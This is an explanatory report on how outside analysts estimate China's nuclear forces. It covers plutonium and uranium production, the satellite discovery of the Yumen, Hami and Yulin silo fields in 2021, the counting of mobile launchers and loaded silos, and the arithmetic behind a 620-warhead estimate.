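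China could make more weapon-grade uranium more easily than it could make more plutonium. Zhang (2026) found in satellite images three new enrichment plants, at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, that could start up as early as late 2026. They would raise China's enrichment capacity to about 16 million SWU a year. A tenth of that capacity could produce another 14 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium in less than two years. However, these are civilian plants, and the planned growth of nuclear power explains most of the expansion. China's reactors should need more than 14 million SWU a year by 2030.

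### The fast reactors at Xiapu

The most likely source of new plutonium is a pair of CFR-600 reactors on the coast at Xiapu in Fujian province. These fast breeder reactors can make more plutonium than they consume. A layer of uranium around the core, called the blanket, absorbs escaping neutrons and partly turns into plutonium. If operators remove the blanket early, this plutonium is even purer than weapon-grade.

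China has announced little about the reactors' progress. According to Chinese sources that Zhang cites, the first joined the electricity grid in early 2024 and later passed a week-long test at full power. He thinks the second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026. Thermal images from October fit this, but both reactors discharge their cooling water at the same place, so water temperature alone can't show which one is running.

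Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the two reactors could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 3 to 5 kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for 66 to 110 warheads a year, close to the annual increase in the Pentagon's estimate between 2020 and 2024. To go from 1,000 warheads to 1,500 at 4 kilograms each, China would need about six years of production from both reactors.

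Albright and colleagues show how to estimate, without any Chinese data, that the two CFR-600 reactors could together make 330 kilograms of plutonium a year. Superphénix, a French breeder twice as powerful as a CFR-600, was designed to make 330 kilograms a year in its blanket, so each Chinese reactor should make half as much. Scaling up from Monju, a smaller Japanese breeder, gives only 130 kilograms each, or 52 to 87 warheads a year from the pair. China could make more warheads, though, by mixing the very pure blanket plutonium with plutonium of slightly lower quality. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan estimates that China's civilian plants as a whole could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 from the 2030s, if China ignored the political risks.

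China says the reactors are civilian, but according to the Pentagon it has also called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project". China has stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stock, which was only 40.9 kilograms in its last declaration, for 2016. Neither fact proves a military purpose, but the missing reports make China's claim harder to check.

Some experts consider fast reactors an extremely inefficient way to make weapons plutonium. Albright and colleagues reply that the plutonium would be a cheap by-product of generating electricity. Their argument is convincing if China would build and run the reactors anyway, but the reactors would still have to run reliably. France, Germany, Japan and the United States all failed to make large breeders work commercially. China's small experimental reactor was connected to the grid for just 26 hours in 2011 and not at all in the next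 two years. Russia has done much better, and it helped China with the CFR-600.

Russia supplies the first reactor's fuel under a 2018 agreement that forbids any military use of the material it produces. Park and Rust, in *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (2024), therefore called an American official's statement that Russia was "literally" fuelling China's weapons programme misleading. Albright and colleagues point out that the agreement covers only one reactor and doubt that Russia would notice a violation or confront China over it. Zhang has since heard from an industry source that the second reactor also uses Russian fuel. If so, the ban should cover that reactor too, though Russia would still have to enforce it.

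### Separating the plutonium and making warheads

To use plutonium from a reactor, China must first dissolve the irradiated uranium and chemically extract the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Albright and colleagues estimate that each CFR-600 has more than 30 tonnes of uranium oxide in the part of the blanket around the sides of the core, and that operators would normally replace it every year. China's pilot reprocessing plant at Jiuquan can in theory handle 50 tonnes a year. It broke down ten days into its 2010 trial and had separated only 25.4 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2015.

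China is building much larger plants at Jinta, also in Gansu. It finished the first, which can process 200 tonnes a year, about five years late. Kristensen and colleagues expect a second by the end of the decade and a third in the early 2030s. The plants are mainly meant to reprocess fuel from ordinary power stations, but they could also reprocess the blankets.

At full capacity, the first plant alone could separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year from power station fuel. NPEC's *How Much Nuclear Weapons Material Might China Make*, which introduces a projection by Zhang, warned that by 2030 China could have enough additional plutonium and enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. Plutonium from power stations can be used in weapons, but it gives off more heat and radiation than weapon-grade plutonium. Albright and colleagues think China is unlikely to use it because China would have to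 change its warhead designs, and the new designs would be less reliable.

They also say China might restart the old Guangyuan reactor, which could make 160 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. American officials told them in the 2000s that China was keeping it on standby. They call any conclusion highly uncertain, although later satellite images show building work and an almost continuous source of heat at or near the reactor.

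China is also expanding the plants that turn plutonium into warheads. Satellite images show new and upgraded buildings at Pingtong, where China is believed to make plutonium cores, and at Zitong, where it makes and assembles other weapon parts. This suggests China wants to make warheads faster, but the expansion does not add to its plutonium stock. Part of the work at Pingtong may be to recover the cores of old warheads for use in new ones.

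## How the silo fields at Yumen and Hami were found in 2021

Satellites can photograph missile silos under construction, though not stocks of plutonium. Between June and August 2021, researchers using commercial and free satellite images published the locations of the three desert silo fields. China had only about 20 ICBM silos in service at the time. Work on the first field had begun more than a year before the public heard of it.

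### The domes at Jilantai

The discovery began with a short film of a military exercise, shown on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen of FAS worked out where the exercise had taken place by comparing features in the film with satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, as his colleague Matt Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026).

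The missile training area had silos of a new type. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, the Pentagon credited Kristensen's find in its 2020 report and judged the silos too small for the DF-5, the only ICBM that China then kept in silos.

At Jilantai, analysts could see the excavation before a shelter covered it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* traces the construction of one silo there. Workers began preparing the site in July 2019. By early August they had dug a deep hole 6 metres wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 metres wide, and in September they put a shelter over it. They finished the silo under the shelter, then removed the shelter and continued work on roads and control buildings in the open.

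The first four silos at Jilantai had solid shelters that looked like large garages. In early 2021 China switched to inflatable domes, like those over indoor tennis courts, each covering about 4,125 square metres and fitted with airlocks for people and vehicles. The domes keep out sandstorms and winter temperatures below −25 °C, which can crack fresh concrete. They also hide the work from satellites, but a dome is far bigger and more distinctive than the silo underneath, so the same domes elsewhere in China would be good reason to suspect more silos.

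### Searching the desert

In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, warned Congress about China's new silos. Kristensen and Jeffrey Lewis, who led the East Asia programme at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, then separately began searching satellite images of the Chinese interior.

Lewis's colleague Decker Eveleth found the first field in late June, in the desert near Yumen in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 construction sites, more than 100 of them under shelters. The Washington Post (2021) first reported the discovery on 30 June, giving a count of 119 sites and noting that the two men had spent weeks going through images.

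The images came from Planet Labs, an American company whose small Dove satellites photograph the same ground almost every day at a resolution of about 3 metres per pixel. A dome covers roughly 460 pixels, easily enough to recognise it, while a 6-metre silo shaft is only two pixels wide.

Sharper commercial images existed, but each covered only about 30 square miles (78 square kilometres). Lewis and Eveleth put the Yumen site at about 700 square miles, so covering it once would have taken more than 20 sharp images, even for an analyst who already knew where it was. Covering all of Gansu would have taken more than 5,000. Lewis and Eveleth concluded that they could not have found the field without frequent pictures of very large areas. They needed detail only later, to work out what was at each site.

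Daily satellite coverage also let the researchers check older images. They first told journalists that construction had begun after February 2021, but a closer look at the older images showed work dating from March 2020 that they had overlooked.

Korda found the second field on 23 July by searching outwards from Yumen. It was 380 kilometres to the north-west, near Hami in Xinjiang, and was laid out in the same grid pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported domes over at least 14 sites and cleared ground at 19 more. Korda projected about 110 silos in all, because the outline of the whole complex was already visible.

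The number of silos at Hami can be estimated from their spacing and the area of the complex. On a triangular grid with 3 kilometres between neighbours, each silo takes up about 7.8 square kilometres (3² × √3/2). FAS measured the complex at roughly 800 square kilometres, which would hold about 100 silos, and Hami ended up with 110.

Rod Lee of the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported the third field on 12 August in *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*. The field is near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, and analysts now usually call it Yulin. Lee used free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of 10 metres at best. He counted 29 construction sites, 13 of them under domes.

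Lee projected at least 30 to 36 silos because the Rocket Force usually deploys launchers in groups of six or 12. The field now has 90. Lee had less evidence than Korda, because the silos at Yulin stand in a looser pattern and each has its own fence, so he had no outer boundary from which to estimate the final size.

### Silos or wind turbines

The domes were the strongest clue, but the researchers had others. At sites without a dome yet, they could see workers digging circular pits. The sites were about 3 kilometres apart. Lewis and Eveleth thought several larger structures, built in open trenches for later burial, might be launch control centres. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each of these structures to ten of the suspected silos.

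Some Chinese commentators said instead that the Yumen sites were for wind power. A user called Godzilla argued in a military forum's *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread* that they were the bases of two 200-megawatt wind farms, one with 50 turbines and the other with about 70. A rule of thumb is to place turbines at least 15 rotor diameters apart, which is almost 2,500 metres for 165-metre rotors. Project listings also showed that developers were planning a very large wind power base in the area.

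Press TV (2021) reported that other people in China were also suggesting that the sites were for wind turbines. In a post quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*, Hu Xijin, the editor of the *Global Times*, instead suggested that Lewis was talking nonsense and didn't know the basic features of the DF-41, the missile Lewis expected to see in the silos. China designed the DF-41 for launch from trucks, but the South China Morning Post pointed out that it can also go in a silo.

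The domes were harder to explain as part of a wind farm than the sites' other features. They matched domes at a missile training area, and FAS had not seen them on this scale anywhere else in China. The wind-farm theory still had some basis in July 2021, because turbines also stand on round foundations and wind farms also need roads and buried cables.

FAS also looked at a real wind farm in Inner Mongolia. In coarse images its pattern resembled that of the silo fields, but its structures were much closer together. Sharper images showed that they were also much smaller and of a different shape. A radar image of one Yumen dome was less helpful, because it showed activity in the centre, where a silo would be, but no clear outline of one.

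The best evidence came when workers took the shelters down, removing at least 29 at Yumen by the end of October 2021. Underneath were what looked like silo hatches, which wind turbines don't have, on raised mounds of earth. Beside them were small buildings and access roads with curves wide enough for missile trucks. The sites closely resembled the finished silos at Jilantai, where a satellite had photographed what appeared to be a crew loading a missile.

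However, there were also wind turbines going up around Yumen, apparently connected to the silos, according to Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?*, which cites an engineer named James Lewis who went through a year of images. FAS also saw some evidence of turbines among the silos, and noted that some American silos stand close to wind farms too.

The argument continued after the shelters came off the silos. Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* (2023) objected that a large silo force would contradict Chinese strategy, and that strategic silos should be about 10 kilometres apart. The first objection makes the silos surprising, but it can't outweigh pictures of them. The second has some force, since Lewis also found the spacing odd. It reminded him of an American plan from the late 1970s to move 200 missiles among 4,600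 shelters. He therefore suspected that China would build more silos than missiles, but that doesn't cast doubt on whether the silos are real.

### How long the fields went unnoticed

| Field | First digging | Publication | Delay | Sites visible at publication | Final number of silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 15 to 16 months | 119 or 120 | 120 |
| Hami | Start of March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | Almost 5 months | 33 | 110 |
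| Yulin | By mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | About 3 months | 29 | 90 |

The shrinking delays make outsiders look quicker to detect construction than they were. The delays differ mostly because China began digging the three fields at different times, spread over 14 months, while all three publications came within about six weeks of each other. Had China started all three fields in March 2020, the same search would probably have found them all more than a year after construction began.

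Planet's satellites were photographing Yumen throughout those months, but analysts were not looking there. There was also less to notice early on, because China put up only 11 shelters at Yumen between March and October 2020, all solid sheds, and did most of the construction after February 2021. Even so, FAS and others had already seen similar sheds over silos at Jilantai and two older missile sites. Someone who had checked the Yumen desert for such sheds in late 2020 could have found the field at least six months earlier.

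### What US intelligence already knew

In August 2021, outside analysts published an article headlined *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (The Washington Post, 2021). The headline is true if "revealed" means "told the public", but the researchers probably did not find the fields before the US government did, at least in the case of Yumen.

American officials had predicted a build-up before the silo fields were found. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that China would probably at least double its stockpile within a decade (Bugos and Masterson, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, 2021). From 2018 to 2020 the Pentagon wrote in its annual reports that China appeared to be considering silos for the DF-41. But the officials gave the public no details to support their forecasts, as Kristensen and Korda complained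 in *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021).

The best evidence of earlier knowledge is *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (Richard, 2021), written testimony given to the Senate on 20 April 2021, ten weeks before the Yumen story. Its list of Chinese advances included the deployment of silos for solid-fuel ICBMs "on a potentially large-scale". The public then knew of only about 16 such silos, all at Jilantai, a training area. China had already been digging at Yumen for 13 months and at Hami for seven weeks.

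Richard also said he learned something new about China's forces every week. *STRATCOM commander calls on Congress to update US triad* (Dickstein, 2021) reports that he had just banned intelligence more than a month old from briefings on Chinese nuclear weapons because it was probably out of date. This would make sense if his analysts were watching new silo sites appear, but other kinds of news could also explain it.

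Although "potentially" could be a guess based on Jilantai, the Pentagon had described the silos there in its 2020 report. It would be strange if an intelligence service with its own satellites had not then looked for more.

Officials' later statements are weaker evidence, because officials had an interest in appearing well informed. The White House and the Pentagon did not respond when The Washington Post asked about Yumen. After the Hami report, Strategic Command wrote on Twitter that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). Strategic Command had spoken publicly of a build-up, but had never mentioned a field at Yumen or Hami.

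On 12 August, Richard told a conference that he usually had to pay people to do this kind of work and advised anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China to "keep looking". The same day, the Washington Times (2021) reported that Pentagon officials had mentioned a third field without giving its location, and Lee published the location. The officials may have learned of the field from secret sources or from Lee's institute, which belongs to the Air Force.

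The following March, Richard (2022) told the Senate in *Statement of Charles A. Richard* that commercial satellite images had "revealed" the three fields three months after his earlier appearance. He did not say that Strategic Command had learned of them that way, and citing a public source let him avoid exposing secret ones. He also said each field had about 120 silos, which is a third too many for Yulin.

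No declassified document yet shows when American analysts first saw the fields. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* described it as curious that the Pentagon left outsiders to publish the discovery, since it had released declassified pictures of other countries' weapons before. Outside publication did help the Pentagon, because readers who distrusted official warnings could check the images for themselves.

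The outside researchers were not wholly independent of the government either, because Richard's testimony had prompted them to search. His hint could have made them too ready to see silos, but it does not explain the hatches under the domes.

### The silos China has built

Kristensen and colleagues now count 120 silos at Yumen in an area of about 1,110 square kilometres, 110 at Hami in about 1,030, and 90 at Yulin in about 830. The first estimate of Yumen's area was much larger, at 700 square miles (about 1,800 square kilometres), perhaps because it included more of the surrounding empty land. Yumen and Hami each have a perimeter around the entire complex and at least one underground installation. The team has seen no underground facilities near Yulin, and only Hami has a rail transfer station.

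The fields are deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The older DF-5 silos were within range, which may be one reason China chose the northern deserts.

China is also building 30 silos for the DF-5 in three mountainous areas of central and eastern China. Together with the 320 in the northern deserts, they bring the total to about 350. The DF-5 uses liquid fuel, whereas the missiles intended for the desert silos use solid fuel and can be launched more quickly. Lewis and Eveleth had already noticed apparent DF-5 silos under construction in 2021, at Sundian in Henan province and Tongdao in Hunan. They knew where to look because both places already had missile brigades. Without that information, a few silos scattered through mountains would be much harder to find than 120 domes on a desert plain.

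### What the method can miss

Cloud hid the start of the Jinkouhe plant from American analysts. It is less of a problem over desert, but satellite coverage still has gaps. In April and May 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. On days without a usable image, they could not tell whether the other silos were covered too.

The covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath. The team thinks the covers hid repairs to silo lids, whose faults American intelligence had linked to corruption. Confirming that the silos exist is much easier than establishing whether they contain missiles.

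Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. Korda explains that analysts can detect very small changes, such as tracks left by heavy vehicles on a road, by comparing two radar images of the same place. Ordinary satellite images have also improved. He says several companies now sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, and others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. If so, analysts who can afford the images no longer have to choose between wide coverage and sharp detail, as they did in 2021.

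Sharper pictures may not expose a decoy. Lewis and Eveleth quote a 1992 history in which John Lewis and Hua Di write that China decided to build many fake DF-5 silos, shallow holes made to look like real silos. From above, a shallow hole and a deep one can look alike once both have a lid. Images taken during construction are therefore more useful for spotting decoys than images of finished silos, but China covered most of the new silos while building them.

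Underground work is even harder to interpret, because satellite images can show that workers have removed a lot of earth but not what they have put there. Near Hami, FAS found what appeared to be four tunnels leading into a mountain, with large heaps of excavated soil beside them. It also found sets of three parallel tubes in trenches at Hami and Yulin. FAS suggested that these places might store missiles or warheads, but stressed that it had no evidence of this.

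Searching for a known pattern finds only sites that resemble earlier ones. FAS warned in 2021 against confirmation bias and said there might be more sites that nobody had spotted. To make the search more systematic, Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* measures bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance to a railway at the three known fields, so that analysts can look for similar land elsewhere. This narrows the search, but three fields are a small sample, and China could build the next one in different terrain or under different construction covers. Kristensen and colleagues still list only three fields in their 2026 count.

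Outside analysts also depend on the companies that own the satellites. Many images are too expensive for individual researchers, and licences restrict what buyers can publish. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists had to temporarily take down some of its silo pictures because Maxar, one of its suppliers, did not allow anyone to overlay its images on a competitor's.

Governments can also cut off the supply of satellite images. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold them indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The ban covered images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*. The government's request was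 voluntary. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images of parts of the region, but told Gohd, in *It probably will start a precedent*, that it had not acted on a specific government request.

These restrictions did not cover China. In May 2026 Torode, Chen and Kawoosa of Reuters published an investigation based on satellite images of the desert around the silos, where China was building bunkers, communications sites and more than 80 pads that mobile launchers or air defence units might use. In a crisis over Taiwan, the US government could make the same request for Chinese territory, and analysts would lose the daily images that revealed the Yumen silos. They would still have free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which were good enough for Lee to find the domes at Yulin but are too coarse to show activity at a single silo.

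## Counting mobile launchers and telling full silos from empty ones

Unlike silos, mobile launchers move, and they may be in a garage, in a tunnel or on a mountain road when a satellite passes overhead. Analysts therefore count garages more often than the launchers themselves. They work out which brigades exist, where each is based and which missile it has, then multiply the number of brigades of each type by the number of launchers such a brigade normally has.

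### How analysts identify a brigade

Kristensen and colleagues explain that the Rocket Force has six regional commands for missile operations, called Bases 61 to 66, with six to eight brigades each. The first two digits of a brigade's number identify its command, so the 647 Brigade belongs to Base 64, which covers north-western China.

Analysts need other evidence to link a number to a place and a missile. US Air Force researchers used Chinese-language sources to compile dossiers on each unit's history, location, leaders and equipment for Air University's *PLA Rocket Force Organization Executive Summary*. Eveleth (2023) found in *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force Order of Battle 2023* that China had doubled its number of combat missile brigades in ten years.

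Some of the evidence comes from material that China itself publishes. Ji (2025) explains in *Tracking the DF Express* that the armed forces post approved pictures of exercises on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and that these can reveal a unit's commanders and weapons. The state broadcaster CCTV keeps a high-definition archive of military programmes, and local governments sometimes publish purchasing notices.

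This material can mislead. CCTV reuses old footage, so a clip of a missile may not show what a brigade has now. Private video makers invent weapons to attract viewers, and AI-generated pictures circulate widely. Even a deleted post isn't necessarily a leak. Ji describes one the Chinese army removed in 2019 because it quoted a poem by a man the government considers a traitor.

Satellite images can confirm the type of missile if a launcher is outside. The DF-26 rides on a truck with six axles and the DF-31AG, an ICBM, on one with eight. But the launchers for the DF-41 and the DF-61, an ICBM that China first displayed in 2025, look identical. Kristensen and colleagues could not tell which of the two a satellite had photographed at Chifeng in March 2026. At another base, trucks that resemble DF-26 launchers appear to be ordinary transporters. Analysts have variously reported that the 621 Brigade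 in Sichuan has the DF-31A or the DF-31AG, which can reach the United States, or the DF-26, which cannot.

### The garages at Zhangye

The figure of 24 launchers for the 647 Brigade's base at Zhangye is the capacity of its two garages, which have 12 bays each. The brigade would have that many only if every bay held a launcher, and the garage roofs hide what is inside. Some bays may be spare or meant for command vehicles or missile transporters, and some launchers may not have arrived yet. Kristensen and colleagues think China has finished the base and that it now seems operational, but their table of brigades still lists it as under construction and has a question mark after "DF-26". A note to the table puts the garages' capacity at 32 launchers, compared with 24 in the text.

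In March 2022, an estimated 24 DF-26 launchers took part in a large exercise about 240 kilometres south of Zhangye. The team thinks the launchers may have been there for training before joining the 647 Brigade. If so, the exercise supports the figure of 24, but nobody has confirmed the link. The exercise also shows how an analyst could count the same launchers twice, once at a training area and once as garage bays.

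Counting the garages at a brigade's main base can also give too low a number. Several ICBM brigades have launch units at separate sites, and an analyst who hasn't found them all will miss some launchers.

The Zhangye figure of 24 launchers can't be applied to the whole DF-26 force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 of these launchers in eight brigades, an average of 37 or 38 per brigade. With 24 each, eight brigades would have only 192. Some bases may be much larger than Zhangye. The 611 Brigade in Anhui province, for example, has almost completed a huge expansion with a layout unlike any other known Rocket Force base. However, 300 is also the Pentagon's figure, and the published garage counts do not independently support it.

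DF-31A mobile ICBM brigades used to have six launchers each as standard and now have 12. The team counts two of these brigades, with about 24 launchers in total, and seven DF-31AG brigades, with 84 launchers at 12 each. The garages at the DF-41 bases suggest about 28 more, for a total of 136. If the DF-31A and DF-31AG brigades still had six launchers each, the total would be only 82.

### More launchers than missiles

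The 136 mobile launchers, 18 older DF-5 silos and 320 desert silos add up to 474, one fewer than the 475 ICBM launchers that Kristensen's FAS team counts. The 30 DF-5 silos that China is still building would raise the total to 504, still 46 short of the Pentagon's 550. The Pentagon must therefore be counting some launchers that the FAS team does not, which could be spare trucks, trucks in larger brigades or the roughly 15 training silos at Jilantai.

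The gap between the Pentagon's 550 launchers and its 400 ICBMs apparently did not change in a year, since the Federation of American Scientists reported the same two figures from the December 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report. (In later articles the FAS team described the 550 as an increase of 50 launchers, which doesn't fit its earlier account.)

The number of missiles limits how many silos can be full. If each of the 136 mobile launchers and 18 older silos had one missile, 246 of the 400 missiles would be left for the 320 desert silos, so at least 74 of those silos would be empty. Some of the other 246 could also be empty, because China may keep many missiles in depots, use them for tests or hold them as reloads for mobile launchers.

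An earlier estimate suggests that the Pentagon's missile figure does include missiles in storage. The Pentagon's 2022 report listed 300 ICBM launchers and 300 missiles for China at the end of 2021. *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*, from the Federation of American Scientists, put the number of operational launchers outside the new fields at about 140. For the other 160 missiles to be in launchers, China would have had to load half of the desert silos by then, and many were still under construction. Four years later, the Pentagon claimed only that "more than 100" of the silos had been loaded.

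Missiles can also outnumber launchers, so a count of mobile launchers can understate the number of missiles in stock. China has nearly two DF-26 missiles for each truck, which can reload after firing, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China added 50 of these missiles in 2025, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A silo count, by contrast, tends to overstate the number of missiles ready to fire.

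The distinction between full and empty silos caused political trouble in 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Now Has More ICBM Launchers than the US*, General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in a letter on 26 January that China had more ICBM launchers than the United States. The United States had 450 silos, 50 of them empty. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that Strategic Command must have counted nearly all the desert silos to reach a higher total for China, although none at Yulin seemed complete by the cut-off date of October 2022. Cotton also wrote in the letter that China had fewer ICBMs than the United States and fewer warheads on them. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee nevertheless claimed that China was "rapidly approaching parity".

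### A few missiles among many silos

China may have intended to leave many of its silos empty. A silo is easy to find and can't move, so an accurate missile can destroy it. Yumen reminded Lewis of an American plan to solve this problem for the MX missile with a shell game. Crews would regularly move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile. The Soviet Union would not know which shelters were full, so it would have to attack all 4,600 to be sure of destroying all 200. One version of the plan used silos as the shelters.

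In 2021, Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that China was doing the same, while Eveleth was neutral. The main evidence was the regular layout at Yumen, which looked much more like the American plan than like China's older ICBM bases, where silos are scattered.

Chinese planners reportedly studied the American shell-game idea in the 1980s before choosing the cheaper option of fake DF-5 silos, which cannot launch missiles. In a shell game, every silo must be able to launch a missile, and the country needs vehicles, roads and crews to move the missiles around in secret. Kristensen and colleagues think two of the old DF-5 brigades may still have decoys beside their five or six real silos.

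### Whether China has loaded the silos

In December 2024 the Pentagon wrote that China had loaded "at least some" of the desert silos. A year later, its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) said that China had "likely" loaded "more than 100", all with missiles of the DF-31 family. It did not say when China had loaded them or how many were in each field.

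Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, replied that the FAS team regularly monitored all three fields and had not found enough evidence to corroborate this. By their 2026 estimate, Kristensen and colleagues had examined several types of images from several companies and found no widespread loading. They stress that China may have loaded the silos without being observed.

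Once its lid is shut, a full silo looks the same as an empty one in a satellite photograph. The Federation of American Scientists warned in 2023 that such a photograph cannot even show for certain whether a silo is finished. Analysts therefore need a picture of the loading itself. A picture of a crew lowering a missile into a silo would be good evidence that the silo was full that day, but the chance of getting one depends on how long the silo stays open and how often a satellite takes a clear, sharp picture of it.

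For a single loading, the chance is roughly the time the silo is open divided by the time between pictures. If a silo is open for four hours and a satellite photographs it once every 30 days, the chance is 4 in 720, or about 0.6 per cent. To be sure of catching the loading, the satellite would have to return at least every four hours. With 100 loadings, analysts have 100 chances to see one. The following table shows the probability that they would miss all 100 if the loadings took place at random, unrelated times:

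| Time each silo is open | One picture a day | One picture a week | One picture every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Almost zero | 9% | 57% |
| 24 hours | Zero | Almost zero | 3% |
| 48 hours | Zero | Almost zero | 0.1% |

China has not revealed how long it takes to load a missile into a silo. The Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* reports that satellite images showed open hatches on all four silos that workers in Russia were upgrading for a new ICBM, some for days at a time. But that was construction work, and a trained crew could probably load a finished silo faster.

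The real chance of missing every loading is higher than the table shows. Crews could work under a tall cover or at night, when ordinary satellites can't photograph them. They could also load several silos on the same day or wait until a satellite had passed. In the near-daily images that revealed the Yumen field, a 20-metre missile vehicle is only about seven pixels long. Analysts might notice a vehicle that size beside a silo, but they could hardly prove that it was loading a missile.

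The absence of pictures of loading is weak evidence against the Pentagon's claim if loading takes a few hours, and much stronger evidence if it takes a day or more. Other signs are mixed. China is still building at all three fields, and Kristensen and colleagues think the fields may be some years away from full operation. But at its September 2025 parade, China displayed a vehicle marked "DF-31BJ", which may be a loader for these silos. The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military also uses for silos.

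The Pentagon may have better evidence than images. Korda suggests that it relied on informants or intercepted communications. It does learn of events that outsiders miss. Its 2025 report revealed that China had fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, an event that had received very little public attention. But this doesn't confirm that the silos in the three fields are full, because the missiles were fired from a training centre and rocket launches are far easier to detect from a distance than a crew at a silo.

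Kristensen and colleagues estimate that over 300 of China's 475 ICBM launchers may have missiles. This figure "allegedly" includes the 100 or more in the desert, a claim that FAS uses but has not been able to verify.

### The faulty lids

A completed silo may also not work. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported a US intelligence assessment that corruption in China's rocket forces and arms industry had left some silos with lids that did not open properly for a launch. In its 2025 report the Pentagon listed the lids among "observed instances of capability shortfalls".

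The Pentagon had not mentioned such faults in its October 2023 report. In *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles*, the Federation of American Scientists asked whether the Pentagon had known of the assessments when it wrote the report and, if so, why it had left them out. Congress was using these reports to judge how fast China's nuclear forces were growing, and a count of launchers does not show that some of them may be unable to fire.

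The covers over silos at Yumen in spring 2024 fit the intelligence on the lids. Repairing or replacing a lid leaves the silo open for a long time, so it needs protection from sand and weather. Nobody has published a picture of the work underneath, so the link is inferred from the timing and shape of the covers. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon also said that the corruption investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair its silos, which would have made them readier for use.

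These repairs are evidence that the desert silos are not cheap fakes, since a shallow hole needs no working lid, but they are consistent with an American-style shell game, in which every silo has to work. A shell game, however, requires crews to keep moving missiles, and each move means opening two silos and driving a very large vehicle between them. Over several years, satellites would have many more chances to photograph these moves than to photograph a single round of loading, and no one has reported seeing any.

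China may have another way to protect missiles in silos, which would reduce its need to hide them. The Pentagon believes the loaded silos are for what China calls an early warning counterstrike, in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads arrived.

The simplest explanation for the empty silos is that China dug them faster than it could build missiles. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN finding that sites connected with missile production and the Rocket Force had grown by 21 million square feet (about 2 million square metres) since early 2020, though many of these sites also serve conventional missiles. The Pentagon's total of 400 ICBMs did not rise between its last two reports, so if China is filling the silos, it isn't doing so quickly.

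Even if China doesn't move missiles between silos, the empty silos help protect the full ones. If about 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles and the United States doesn't know which, it would have to aim at least 320 warheads at the fields to be sure of hitting every missile. That is about three warheads for every Chinese missile, compared with 23 for every American missile under the MX plan.

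## Turning missiles and submarines into a number of warheads

Once analysts have estimated how many launchers China has, they still have to decide how many warheads to count. For each type of missile, they calculate:

warheads = launchers × share with a nuclear role × warheads per missile

They add up the results, then add any warheads that China has probably made for launchers not yet in service. For the DF-26, 300 launchers × one third × one warhead gives 100. The following table shows how the same calculation leads to the total of 620 that Kristensen and colleagues at FAS published in 2026:

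| Weapon | Launchers | Share counted | Warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 regional missile | 300 | One third | 1 | 100 |
| DF-5A ICBM | 6 | All | 1 | 6 |
| DF-5B ICBM | 12 | All | 5 | 60 |
| DF-5C ICBM | 5 | All | 1 | 5 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | All | 1 | 104 |
| DF-31B ICBM in the desert silos | 320 | Just under half | 1 | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile ICBM | 28 | All | 3 | 84 |
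| JL-3 submarine missile | 72 tubes | All | 1 | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 aircraft | All | 1 | 20 |
| Launchers not yet in service | – | – | – | 19 |
| Total | | | | 620 |

ICBMs account for 409 of these warheads, about two thirds. Their 475 launchers include five of the new DF-5 silos and 104 mobile launchers for the DF-31A and DF-31AG. Nine full brigades of 12 would have four more mobile launchers than that.

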